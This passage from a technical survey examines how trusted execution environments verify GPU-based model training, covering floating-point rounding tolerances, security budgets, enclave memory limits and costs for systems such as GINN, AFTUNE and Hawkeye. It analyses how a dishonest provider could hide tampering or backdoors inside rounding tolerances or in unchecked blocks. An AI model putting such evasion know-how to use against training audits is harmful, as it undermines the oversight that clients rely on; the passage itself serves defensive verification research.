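In federated learning, the GPU that could speed up an audit belongs to the participant being audited. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Integrity Verification for Federated Learning with TEEs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trust the TEE on the participant's machine but not the participant. Their scheme lets the TEE send the heavy linear operations to that GPU while the model's owner verifies the training. They report that it is more than 13 times as fast as existing schemes in which a TEE retrains a sample of the work.

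That is a much larger gain than GINN's matrix checks achieved, but the figures have different baselines. GINN's figure compares two ways of verifying the same step in one enclave, while Li and colleagues compare their whole framework with earlier audit systems. Their figure also doesn't show how close the audit comes to the speed of ordinary GPU training. As in GINN, the speed is useful only if the TEE can detect false products from the GPU, because otherwise a dishonest participant could falsify the audit along with the training.

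## Telling rounding differences from tampering

Rounding also complicates the simplest kind of check, in which the enclave recomputes a whole training step and compares its gradient with the GPU's. The enclave has to tolerate small differences, so an attacker can hide tampering that stays within that tolerance.

### Why an honest GPU and an honest CPU disagree

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, and a processor rounds to that many digits after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three 16-bit numbers:

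(65504 + (−65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 + (−65504) = 0

The exact value of −65504 + 1 is −65503. Numbers of this size are 32 apart in the 16-bit format, so the processor rounds the result back to −65504.

Each entry of a matrix product can be the sum of thousands of terms, and different processors add them in different orders. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that GPUs differ in the number and size of their compute units, so software splits the same product among them differently. CPUs and GPUs also use different mathematical libraries. Some of these fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

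Rounding differences are mostly repeatable. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a LessWrong post, reports tests of trained models in dozens of hardware and software setups, where repeating a run in the same setup nearly always gave identical bits. Srivastava and colleagues also got identical results when they repeated training on one type of GPU, but training on different types produced different models. An enclave on a CPU can't use the GPU's exact setup, so its results will always differ somewhat from the GPU's.

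Small rounding differences grow over a whole training run. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, changing the GPU type moved the final weights by a distance of about 1.1, while changing the order of the training data moved them by about 133. GINN and the system of Ge and colleagues avoid this build-up because every check starts from the official weights and covers a single step. AFTUNE checks blocks of several layers and steps, so some error still builds up. Jin and colleagues found that this error grew as the blocks covered more layers or more steps.

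Honest machines can also disagree because they generate different random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, did not always produce the same random numbers from the same seed on different GPUs. Lists of up to 40,960 numbers matched on all five GPU types they tried, but one type diverged at 40,961 and another at 69,633. If this happened in a dropout layer, the enclave and the GPU would switch off different units and get very different gradients. They solved the problem by generating long lists in pieces of at most 40,960 numbers. An enclave that rebuilds dropout patterns from seeds, as GINN's does, needs a generator that gives the same numbers on its CPU as on the GPU.

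### The trouble with a single tolerance

Ge and colleagues measure the disagreement at a step as

z = ‖g(GPU) − g(TEE)‖ / C

Here g(GPU) is the gradient the GPU submitted, g(TEE) is the gradient the TEE computed, and C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient. A value of 0.01 means the two gradients differ by 1% of C.

At most steps z is tiny, but on some tasks it is occasionally ten or more times its usual size. Ge and colleagues attribute these cases mainly to examples whose gradients are almost exactly C long, because a rounding difference can then change how much the GPU clips them. This explanation is probably incomplete, because clipping vectors to a maximum length never moves any two of them farther apart, so it cannot by itself magnify a small difference.

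These rare cases make it hard to choose one fixed tolerance. Ge and colleagues recorded every step of one honest run of RoBERTa, and z exceeded 0.0016 at 22 steps. With a tolerance of 0.0016 and a verification rate of 0.1, the enclave would have had a 90% chance of checking at least one of those steps and aborting the run.

A looser tolerance gives a dishonest GPU too much freedom. If the enclave accepted deviations up to 0.0119, the most that Ge and colleagues ever accept for RoBERTa, the GPU could deviate by that amount at each of about 14,210 steps and pass every check. The deviations would add up to 168 times C, as much as 168 entirely forged gradients.

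AFTUNE uses a single tolerance that depends on the number format. Jin and colleagues report that when a model runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits, rounding errors in honest runs are so large that an attacker can exploit the tolerance needed to accept them. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. A provider that normally serves its models in bfloat16 would find that they run somewhat slower and use more memory with 32-bit numbers.

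### A running account of small differences

The solution of Ge and colleagues is to count what the TEE tolerates. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The TEE measures the length of every gradient it receives and aborts the run if the length exceeds C by more than 0.01%. An honest gradient is an average of vectors no longer than C, so it can't be longer than C itself, apart from rounding.
2. The TEE decides at random whether to check the step. If it doesn't select the step, it accepts the gradient without further tests.
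3. If it does select the step, it recomputes the gradient with 32-bit numbers and calculates z.
4. If z is below a threshold, the TEE adds it to a running total and aborts the run if the total exceeds a cap.
5. If z is above the threshold, the TEE recomputes the gradient with 64-bit numbers and calculates z again. If the new value is within a wider limit, the TEE accepts the step as doubtful and adds one to a counter. It aborts the run if the counter exceeds its own limit.
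6. If the new value is outside the wider limit, the TEE aborts the run immediately.

The 64-bit calculation helps because its rounding error is negligible. If z was large only because the TEE's 32-bit arithmetic was inaccurate, the second comparison will give a much smaller value. But an attacker who controls the GPU can submit a tampered gradient that falls within the wider limit. The TEE can't distinguish this from ordinary rounding error, so it accepts only a limited number of doubtful steps.

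The limits differ by model. The CIFAR-10 image classifier had no rare large differences, so Ge and colleagues left out the 64-bit calculation for it. For this model, the TEE treats a step as doubtful if z is between one and two times the threshold.

| | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for z in the 32-bit comparison | 0.00160 | 0.00174 | 0.00073 |
| Cap on the running total | 0.088 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
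| Largest z accepted at a doubtful step | 0.0119 | 0.0049 | 0.0015 |
| Doubtful steps allowed | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| Security budget | 5.48 | 9.50 | 2.51 |

Suppose a dishonest GPU training RoBERTa keeps z just below the threshold at every step. It will reach the cap after 55 checked steps, or about 550 training steps at a verification rate of 0.1. With a single tolerance, it could continue to the end of the run.

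### What the security budget means

Unlike the running total and the counter, the security budget also covers steps that the TEE doesn't check. It is a limit on the sum of z over every step whose deviation is small enough for a check to tolerate. Ge and colleagues prove that if this sum exceeds the budget, the run has at most a 0.05 probability of getting a certificate. At a verification rate of 0.1, the budget is 5.48 for RoBERTa, 9.50 for GPT-2 and 2.51 for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

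RoBERTa's budget has two parts. The TEE checks about a tenth of the steps, so a running total of 0.088 corresponds to about 0.88 over the whole run. By chance, the TEE might check fewer of an attacker's bad steps, and the proof's allowance for this raises the figure to about 1.4. The second part comes from doubtful steps. If 25 of the checked steps are doubtful, that corresponds to 250 in the whole run, or about 350 with the allowance for chance. At 0.0119 each, they add roughly 4.1.

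For GPT-2, about 8.2 of the 9.50 comes from the running total. Its honest runs accumulate more small differences than RoBERTa's, so the cap has to be higher, which gives a dishonest GPU more room to tamper.

Deviations too large to tolerate don't count towards the budget. A check always rejects them, so the usual formula, 1 − (1 − p)^M, gives the chance of catching them. Together, the two guarantees cover any gradient the GPU might submit, provided it arrives before the random decision whether to check that step.

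A budget of 5.48 allows hidden deviations that add up to the length of about five and a half forged gradients of the maximum size, C. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate α, these deviations can move the weights by a total distance of at most 5.48αC. This bound doesn't hold for AdamW, which the language models used, so Ge and colleagues measured the effect at nine points in the training of RoBERTa and three in that of GPT-2. A deviation of 1% of C moved the model about 1% as far towards the attacker's target as a full forged gradient did when both had the same privacy noise, but the ratio varied two- to threefold when the noise was independent.

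The result allows a rough estimate of how much the tolerance weakens detection. A company training GPT-2 that needs the effect of 50 forged gradients could get the equivalent of 9.5 through tolerated deviations and would have to forge only 40.5 outright. At a verification rate of 0.1, its chance of being caught would fall from 99.5% to 98.6%, not counting the separate 0.05 failure probability.

This small loss is acceptable for a company that needs dozens of forged gradients to gain any accuracy, but an attacker planting a backdoor might need far fewer. By the same conversion, GPT-2's cap would give an attacker roughly even odds of hiding the equivalent of seven forged gradients in small deviations. The failure probability of 0.05 is also much higher than GINN's target of 0.001. Lowering it would require a larger budget or more checks.

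### Calibration and false alarms

The limits have to suit the hardware and software in use. Ge and colleagues first studied rounding differences in 32 honest runs, then used eight more to set the language models' limits for the GPU and TEE they would deploy. A new type of GPU or new software in the TEE requires fresh calibration, while new training software on the GPU requires at least a test that the old limits still fit. Their deployed verifier ran on AMD SEV-SNP, so an SGX enclave would need its own calibration.

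Poorly calibrated limits may cause honest runs to fail, but the security guarantee still holds for whatever limits the TEE enforces. An operator who loosened the limits to avoid false alarms would get a larger budget for undetected tampering, and anyone relying on the certificate would need to know the size of that budget.

The budget also depends on the verification rate. With the same limits, the CIFAR-10 budget rises from 2.51 to 5.05 if the TEE checks 5% of the steps, and to 12.66 if it checks 2%.

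The limits apply only to runs of the calibrated length, such as 5,000 steps for CIFAR-10. Rounding differences accumulate during training, so a run twice as long would need a higher cap and have a larger budget. A budget set for a short fine-tuning run therefore can't simply be reused for months of training.

Ge and colleagues aimed for at most one false alarm in 1,000 honest runs. They tested this on only one run that they had not used for calibration, in which a larger version of RoBERTa learned to recognise duplicate questions. They put the probability of a false alarm in that run below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This probability reflects only which steps the TEE might have selected during that run, not how another run would behave.

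No such tests exist for GPT-2 or CIFAR-10. On the calibration runs, the estimated probabilities were at most 0.0000087 for GPT-2 and 0.00011 for CIFAR-10. GPT-2 has the smallest safety margin, since its worst calibration run was expected to use 73% of the cap. If honest differences were 30% larger than estimated, GPT-2 would miss the target of one in 1,000.

The speed tests, which used different GPU software from some of the calibration runs, provide some reassuring evidence. In these tests, the TEE made 3,770 checks of honest language-model training. Only one needed the 64-bit calculation, and it passed.

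### Making both sides compute the same bits

If the enclave could reproduce the GPU's arithmetic exactly, it would need no tolerance or security budget. Any difference would show that something had gone wrong, and the enclave could compare short hashes instead of full gradients.

Srivastava and colleagues developed one way to tell rounding differences from tampering, for an outside auditor who repeats the training on a different GPU. Both machines calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Hardware differences first appear in the last few digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them.

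The two machines can round differently when a value lies close to the boundary between two possible results. Suppose they were rounding to whole numbers, and the trainer calculated 2.4999 and the auditor 2.5001. The trainer would get 2 and the auditor 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor then rounds down too. If the trainer's value is close to a whole number, it records "ignore" instead, because ordinary rounding gives the same result on both machines. For example, 1.9999 and 2.0001 both round to 2.

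This method produced identical models on every pair of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. Srivastava and colleagues tested it by training ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. They did not test a GPU against a CPU, which an enclave would require.

The main drawback is the storage the log needs. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte. After further compression, the log takes 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The full 100-epoch run of ResNet-50 would need about 7.5 TB. Yet the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, setting the last five bits of each 32-bit number to zero, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests.

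Training with rounding and logging took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as training without them, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues don't state the precision of the baseline training. If the baseline was also 64-bit, the slowdown compared with ordinary 32-bit training would be much larger, because many GPUs are far slower at 64-bit arithmetic.

A dishonest trainer could also put false entries in the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would achieve little, because the auditor follows the log only when its own value is close to a rounding boundary. However, in the algorithm they give, only the trainer checks for closeness to a boundary. An enclave using the method should also make this check, or a false log could shift many values by one rounding step.

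Verde, a 2025 system by Arun and colleagues, takes the more direct approach of fixing the order of the arithmetic with reproducible operators. In principle, this could work on any processor that follows the same floating-point standard, including the enclave's CPU. Badash and colleagues cite Verde when they warn that turning off non-deterministic hardware features often causes significant slowdowns, but they give no figure. One likely reason for the slowdowns is that programmers can't choose the order of addition inside Tensor Cores, the units that NVIDIA GPUs use for fast matrix multiplication. For some calculations, these are at least ten times as fast as the GPU's general-purpose cores.

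Deterministic training is possible even for fairly large language models. *ReplayAudit* reports reproducing 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Matching a GPU's results on a CPU is harder, because the CPU has to imitate hardware whose internal workings NVIDIA has only partly documented.

Badash and colleagues worked out these details by giving Tensor Cores carefully chosen inputs. To find the internal precision, for example, they had the hardware add 1, −1 and a small number, and kept reducing the small number until it vanished from the result. They found that NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs add 16 products in two groups of eight, while the newer Hopper GPUs add all 16 at once and keep one more bit. Both cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

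Their program, Hawkeye, reproduces this arithmetic on a CPU. It covers three generations of NVIDIA GPU (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper) and 16-bit and 8-bit formats. In 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices, every bit matched the GPU's result. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes similar software models, refined until they matched the hardware on about 10 million random inputs.

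Hawkeye lets the GPU run at full speed, but reproducing the GPU's calculations on a CPU is extremely slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the number format and the GPU being imitated. An A100, an Ampere GPU, would need less than half a millisecond at its peak speed. Badash and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because an auditor has to reproduce a calculation only once.

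That may be true for settling an occasional dispute, but an enclave that checks a tenth of all steps has to be much faster. One full training step of GPT-2 medium on 8,192 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as 127 of these matrix products, so checking it would take nearly two hours on the same CPU. Combining Hawkeye with Freivalds' check wouldn't help directly, because that check tests whether a product is mathematically correct and can't reproduce the GPU's rounding.

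Hawkeye also handles only matrix products so far. Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model, and they note that convolutions and attention need more reverse engineering. They tested it on matrix routines they wrote themselves, but most training uses NVIDIA's libraries, which may divide up the work differently. There may be another gap, since in one of their examples the same short calculation gave 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, although they later report that these two GPU generations add numbers in the same way.

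Hardware differences are especially awkward in federated learning, where participants may own many kinds of GPU. In 2026, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues published an extension of TrustFL in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* that deals with this problem. Ge and colleagues call it TrustFL+ and describe it as addressing floating-point differences between the GPU and the TEE. Ge and colleagues' own method would require a coordinator to calibrate the limits for every combination of GPU and TEE among the participants, while with Hawkeye the coordinator would need an exact model of every type of GPU.

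## Fitting the check into enclave memory

Recomputing a training step in an enclave takes memory as well as time. The enclave must hold the weights, the gradients and the activations, which are the layer outputs that the backward pass reuses. The GPU in GINN's test machine had 16 GB of memory, but the SGX enclave could use only about 92 MB before it slowed down.

When a machine reserves 128 MB for SGX, enclaves can use 96 MB of it, according to Intel's *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)* (2022). A larger enclave still runs, but the system has to keep moving pages of its data to ordinary memory and back. The processor encrypts each page on the way out, then decrypts and authenticates it on the way in.

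### What paging cost GINN

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues measured this overhead by varying the enclave's heap, the memory that a program can claim while it runs, from 100 to 220 MB. At each size, they timed one training step for each of four ImageNet networks. Larger heaps slowed training, especially for VGG16 and VGG19. The researchers attribute the slowdown to extra encryption and to the bookkeeping for pages moved out of enclave memory. They also enlarged the pieces in which the enclave processes a layer, from 32 to 96 MB, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change slowed training.

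VGG networks have some very large layers. The first fully connected layer of VGG16 has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its weights alone take 411 MB at four bytes each. The convolutional layers need a lot of memory because the program copies patches of the input into a matrix. With 3 × 3 filters, each input value appears in the matrix about nine times, so the 13 MB input to VGG16's second layer becomes a 116 MB matrix.

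GINN claims and releases memory one layer at a time. If a layer doesn't fit even for a single image, the enclave splits it:

- It splits a convolutional layer by channel. VGG16's second layer has 64 input channels, and a 32 MB piece holds the patches of about 17. The enclave can therefore process the layer in four rounds and add up the partial results.
- It splits a fully connected layer by the rows of its weight matrix. Each row produces one output, so the enclave only has to put the results side by side. The 411 MB layer needs 13 pieces of 32 MB.

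Splitting lets the enclave handle a layer of almost any size, but it still has to bring in every weight from outside.

### A language model against the same limit

For a model with 7 billion parameters, even the data that persists from one step to the next is far too large for GINN's enclave. In a common setup described in *MegaTrain* (2026), each weight takes two bytes, and Adam's two running averages take another eight bytes per weight. That comes to 70 GB, about 760 times the 92 MB limit. *AutoHete* (2025) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, including gradients and a 32-bit copy of the weights. Neither figure includes activations, which grow with batch size and text length.

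GINN's enclave performs every update itself, so it would need the weights and Adam's averages at every step. It could process them in pieces because Adam updates each weight separately. But it would still have to decrypt and re-encrypt 70 GB at each step, even when it didn't check the GPU's gradient.

Newer servers have far more protected memory. According to Intel, its Xeon server processors supported at most 256 MB before the third Scalable generation, which raised the maximum to 512 GB per processor and 1 TB on a two-processor machine. Intel raised the limit by changing how SGX encrypts memory, which weakened protection against physical attacks. Microsoft rents out Intel TDX confidential virtual machines with up to 512 GiB of memory, according to its blog post *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026).

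The 7-billion-parameter model would take up 14 to 22% of a 512 GB enclave, so memory alone no longer rules out checking whole training steps of it. The client still has to choose a server with enough enclave memory, since some fifth-generation Xeons support only 64 GB. A model ten times as large would need 700 GB to 1.1 TB, which is about the limit of the largest two-processor machines.

### Cutting the run into blocks

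AFTUNE avoids loading the whole model into the enclave. Jin and colleagues assume only that the enclave can hold the largest weight matrix. They divide a training run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps.

For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and training it on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. If each block covers four layers and eight steps, the grid has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. The four layers in a block hold about 870 million weights, or 1.7 GB in a 16-bit format.

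The provider records only what crosses the edges of the blocks. At every step, it records the activations that pass up from one group of layers to the next and the gradients that pass back down. Every eight steps, it also records the weights and the optimizer's running averages. An enclave can recompute everything inside a block from these records. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the provider stores and hashes nine sets of activations per step for Llama instead of 16.

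Hashing such large arrays one piece after another would delay training. In AFTUNE, the GPU splits each array into small chunks and hashes them in parallel, and the CPU then hashes the list of chunk hashes. The provider sends the final hashes to the client as its commitment and keeps the data.

Storing the weights every eight steps would take a lot of space, so by default the provider saves them only every 64 steps. If the client selects a block in between, the provider repeats the training from the last saved weights. The result must match the committed hash bit for bit, which requires deterministic operations and the same hardware and software. DINOv2-Giant, an image model in the tests, has some nondeterministic operations. Jin and colleagues put the layers containing them in separate blocks and save those blocks' weights every time.

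After training, the client chooses blocks and an enclave checks each one as follows:

1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from the start of the block and compares their hashes with the committed ones.
2. For each step, it loads the activations that entered the block and the gradients that came back from the layers above, and checks those hashes too.
3. It runs the forward and backward passes for these layers and compares the results with the provider's records, allowing for rounding.
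4. It updates its own copy of the weights and goes on to the next step. At the end of the block, it compares its weights with the recorded ones.

### Why the local checks add up

Passing the check shows only that a block's recorded outputs follow from its recorded inputs, and the provider supplied both. The check is useful because each edge belongs to two blocks, as the output of one and the input of the next. For instance, the provider commits to a single hash for the activations that pass from layer 4 to layer 5 at step 20, so it can't use different versions of them when the two blocks are checked.

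Suppose the enclave checks every block and all of them pass. The first group of layers started from the published base model and the client's own examples, and the client can trust the hashes of both. Its outputs must therefore be correct, so the inputs to the second group are correct too, and so on up to the last layer. The last layer's outputs and the client's labels determine the loss and its gradient, so these are also correct. By the same reasoning, the gradients passed back through the layers are correct, as are the updated weights used in the next step. Repeating this reasoning for every step shows that the finished model is correct.

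"Correct" here means correct to within the rounding tolerance. Unlike the system of Ge and colleagues, AFTUNE doesn't keep a running total of small deviations. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in their tests, but their simulated attacker made the whole change at once. Three passes over 100,000 examples would contain more than 2,300 successive groups of eight steps, and a provider could try to spread the change over all of them. Honest training might undo some of the change, so it would take an experiment to find out whether this works.

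An audit of only some blocks has a bigger gap because, as with GINN's spot checks, all the later blocks pass if the client doesn't select the block where the provider altered the weights.

Jin and colleagues reply that the provider can't change the bad block's hashes afterwards, so the client can still detect any further tampering. They conclude that AFTUNE gives the same guarantee as sampled audits of stored files. This comparison overstates AFTUNE's guarantee, because an altered block in a training run affects every later step and the finished model, while a damaged block in a stored file affects only that part of the file.

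The paper's tests used two methods of planting backdoors, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, which edit a model's weights directly. They changed four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the deviations were large and obvious when the enclave checked the affected blocks. But with blocks of two layers, the edit touched only two blocks, and a random audit of 10% of the blocks would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

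### What AFTUNE costs

Jin and colleagues trained two language models and two image models on NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with 96 GB of memory each. They ran the checks on a Xeon Gold 5520+ processor, which supports both SGX and TDX, with 16 GB of TEE memory, the most their platform allowed. Intel lists 64, 128 or 512 GB for processors of that generation, so the low limit seems to be specific to their machine.

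The table gives the results for 2,048 training examples with medium-sized blocks.

| Model | Block (layers × steps) | Training time, without → with recording | Added time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 114.9 → 134.9 s | 17% | 206 GB | 77.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 62.8 → 76.1 s | 21% | 146 GB | 48.2 s |
| DINOv2-Giant | 8 × 8 | 24.1 → 34.8 s | 44% | 19 GB | 25.6 s |
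| ViT-Large | 16 × 8 | 6.8 → 8.9 s | 31% | 2.9 GB | 15.3 s |

Hashing usually causes most of the delay, because the GPU stops training while it hashes. Larger blocks have fewer edges and so need less hashing and storage. For Llama, recording added 36% to the training time with blocks of 2 × 4 and 18% with blocks of 4 × 16. However, each larger block took 76 seconds to check, compared with 21 seconds for a smaller one.

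These results are for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, recording added 33% for Llama, storage rose to 207 GB, and each block took 83 seconds to check. Qwen3-14B was too large to train with AdamW on the GPUs used.

Storage could become a serious problem in longer runs. At 146 GB for 2,048 examples, three passes over 100,000 examples of similar length would produce about 21 TB. Training fewer weights reduces storage only modestly. With LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, Llama still needed about 115 GB because the activations and gradients at the edges take up most of the space.

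Checking is slow compared with training. For Llama, checking seven blocks gives a 99.3% chance of catching a provider who skips half of the steps, and takes one enclave nearly six minutes. Checking half of the blocks takes 51 minutes and gives a 50% chance of finding a single altered block. Checking all 128 takes about 103 minutes, while the GPU finished the training run in 76 seconds. The client can shorten the wait by using several enclaves at once, since each block can be checked separately.

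In the 10% audit that is so effective against poisoned data, the client checks most of the blocks that receive data directly. Ten per cent of Llama's 128 blocks is 13, and only 16 blocks receive data directly.

Audits can occupy the GPU if the provider saves the weights only occasionally, although Jin and colleagues say they don't. Rebuilding the missing weights has to reproduce the GPU's results exactly, which in practice requires the same kind of GPU. For Llama, rebuilding takes up to 15 seconds per block, so preparing seven widely scattered blocks could take longer than the original training.

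A full audit may not be worth doing for a model small enough to fit in enclave memory, because training the model entirely inside the TEE can be faster. Training ViT-Large this way took 211 seconds, while checking all of its blocks one after another would take roughly six to eight minutes.

### Checking during training or afterwards

In GINN, the enclave holds the official weights and the GPU only supplies gradients. In AFTUNE, the provider's GPU holds and updates the weights, and an enclave receives only the blocks that the client selects later. AFTUNE therefore needs so little protected memory and never makes the GPU wait for an enclave.

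Like TrustFL, AFTUNE has no trusted code to limit the updates in unchecked blocks. Even if the training settings call for gradient clipping, the provider can skip it in those blocks, so AFTUNE lacks the protection that GINN gets from clipping every gradient.

An AFTUNE client could recover some of this protection by having an enclave compare the weights at successive block edges and reject any change larger than the agreed settings allow. This would take about one subtraction per weight, far less work than recomputing the block, although the provider would have to rebuild any weights it hadn't saved. Jin and colleagues do not propose this check.

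GINN can also stop a run soon after a tampered step, before anyone uses the model. With AFTUNE, the client may already be using the model when an audit finds the tampering. Jin and colleagues allow audits during training, but warn that the provider could learn from them how often the client checks and which parts of the model it tends to check. They therefore recommend auditing after training if possible, especially if the client plans to focus on particular blocks. *ReplayAudit* builds on this kind of selective checking for runs where the auditor is allowed to see the stored states.

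Auditing afterwards lets a company that notices odd answers months later have the whole run recomputed, provided the records still exist. The contract would have to specify how long the provider keeps the records and treat missing data as a failed check.

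## What the combination costs in speed

In GINN and in the system of Ge and colleagues, but not in AFTUNE, the GPU may have to wait when the enclave falls behind on weight updates or checks.

### A simple cost model

Let t(step) be the time for one training step, including the transfer of the gradient and the enclave's update, and t(check) the time one worker needs to verify a step. The earlier condition for n workers to keep up is then

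n ≥ p × t(check) / t(step)

With fewer workers, the enclave sets the pace. Ge and colleagues approximate the time for a run of T steps as

total time ≈ max( T × t(step), p × T × t(check) / n )

Training and checking go on side by side, so whichever takes longer determines when the certificate is ready. The same rule is easier to use with speeds. If the GPU trains on G images per second and all the workers together can check E images per second, then

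speed ≈ min( G, E/p )

The enclave can keep up with the GPU as long as the verification rate p is at most E/G. Raising p adds almost no time up to that limit, but beyond it, doubling p halves the speed.

### GINN compared with an ordinary GPU

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues used a four-core Xeon E3-1275 v6 processor and an NVIDIA Quadro P5000 GPU. As noted earlier, the GPU processed 60 images per second with ResNet34, while the enclave processed 1.43 alone and 1.79 with Freivalds' check. At these speeds, the enclave can keep up with the GPU only if p is at most 1.79/60, or about 0.03.

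The table applies the model to other verification rates. The two lowest are those Asvadishirehjini and colleagues calculated for ImageNet attacks lasting 181 and 280 steps.

| Verification rate | Images per second | Compared with the enclave alone | Compared with the GPU alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.3× | 3% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 12.5× | 30% |
| 0.038 | 47 | 33× | 79% |
| 0.024 | 60 | 42× | 100% |

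The paper reports a performance gain of 2 to 20 times over training entirely inside the enclave. But checking a tenth of the steps makes training take more than three times as long as it would on the ordinary GPU the traffic-sign company would otherwise rent.

The upper end of the range comes from multiplying two gains. Freivalds' check made verification of the VGG networks about 2.2 times as fast, and checking one step in ten reduces the work by another factor of ten, for a combined gain of 22 times. Multiplying the gains works only while the enclave is the bottleneck. For ResNet34 at p = 0.01, multiplying them would give a gain of 125 times, but the GPU is only 42 times as fast as the enclave.

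Asvadishirehjini and colleagues timed the GPU and the enclave separately and reported no timing for a complete run with both. The figure of 18 images per second is likely to be too high, because the same four cores also have to apply the updates, save the snapshots and exchange data with the GPU.

Both speeds also depend on the software. Training ResNet34 takes roughly 22 billion operations per image, so the P5000's 60 images per second is about 1.3 trillion operations per second, around 15% of its peak. The enclave reached about 6% of the Xeon's peak. A faster GPU program would lower the 0.03 limit, and a faster enclave program would raise it.

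Adding processors also raises the limit. At p = 0.1, four of these Xeons could keep up with the GPU. Alternatively, the GPU could run at full speed and the enclave could finish its checks later. This would shorten the GPU rental, but the certificate would arrive no sooner. In a run of a million steps, about 70,000 checks would remain when the GPU finished, and their weights and gradients would take up nearly 12 TB.

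### End-to-end measurements from 2026

Ge and colleagues timed complete runs on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machine with 64 CPUs and 512 GB of memory. For each language task, they timed one pass over the data, including any checks still pending at the end but excluding start-up. Their baseline was the same private training on the GPU without verification.

The table shows five of their eight language results. In E2E, as in WebNLG, the model turns structured facts into text. In QQP it detects duplicate questions, and in MNLI it determines whether one sentence follows from another.

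| Model and task | GPU alone | Added time at p = 0.1 | Added time at p = 0.15 | Entirely inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WebNLG | 109 s | 5.6% | 11.8% | 9.2× as long |
| GPT-2 medium, E2E | 302 s | 4.4% | 14.2% | 8.4× |
| RoBERTa-base, MNLI | 632 s | 14.9% | 26.3% | 8.0× |
| RoBERTa-large, QQP | 1,724 s | 10.8% | 26.2% | 9.0× |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 1,873 s | 13.5% | 30.2% | 8.5× |

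Across all eight tasks, verification added 4.4 to 14.9% at p = 0.1 and 11.7 to 30.2% at p = 0.15. Ge and colleagues estimated the figures for training entirely inside the TEE by extrapolating from five training steps.

The cost rises so quickly between the two rates because of the TEE's speed. If the TEE takes 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as the GPU for each step, it can check at most 10.9 to 12.5% of the steps without falling behind. A rate of 0.1 is just below that limit, and 0.15 is just above it.

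The timing model also predicts the running times at p = 0.15 fairly well. For RoBERTa-large on MNLI, it predicts 0.15 × 15,863, or about 2,380 seconds, and the measured time was 2,439 seconds. On all four RoBERTa tasks, the prediction is within about 7% of the measured time. For GPT-2, it is 11 to 23% too high, perhaps because five steps are a small sample for estimating the TEE's speed.

The small percentages don't include the cost of the CPUs. By the same calculation, checking at p = 0.1 uses 80 to 92% of the 64 CPUs' capacity. A company can use idle CPUs it already has beside its GPUs, but otherwise it has to pay for a large second machine.

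### Where the GPU waits

Ge and colleagues recorded three kinds of delay:

- **Synchronization** is the time the GPU waits between submitting a gradient and receiving the seed for that step's privacy noise. It includes packing and transferring the gradient as well as the TEE's response.
- **Blocked time** is when training has to stop because the queue of checks has reached its limit.
- **Draining** is the time needed to finish the remaining checks after the last training step.

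The first two overlap, because a blocked TEE is also slow to send the seed, so they can't simply be added together.

Synchronization was the main cause of the slowdown for the smaller models. RoBERTa-base on QQP took 84 seconds longer with verification at p = 0.1, and synchronization accounted for 47 of those seconds. The GPU incurs this delay at every step, so checking fewer steps would not remove it.

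For RoBERTa-large on QQP, the queue caused longer delays as the rate p rose. Blocked time grew from 62 seconds at p = 0.1 to 345 at p = 0.15 and 933 at p = 0.2. Synchronization time grew from 110 to 361 and then 888 seconds, mostly because the GPU was waiting for the blocked TEE. Draining took less than six seconds on every language task at p = 0.1 because the queue's limit prevents a large backlog.

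Speed also depends on how the TEE divides its CPUs. It can use all of them for one check or run several checks at once with fewer CPUs each. Running four checks at once increased the typical time per check by 29% and the total running time by 18%. Running more checks at once also keeps more copies of the training state in memory.

### The price of a higher chance of detection

Low overhead is useful only if the verification rate, p, is high enough to catch the attacker. The next table shows the measured overheads and the chance of catching a run with 50 tampered steps, which is 1 − (1 − p)^50.

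| Workload | Verification rate | Added time | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.02 | 13% | 64% |
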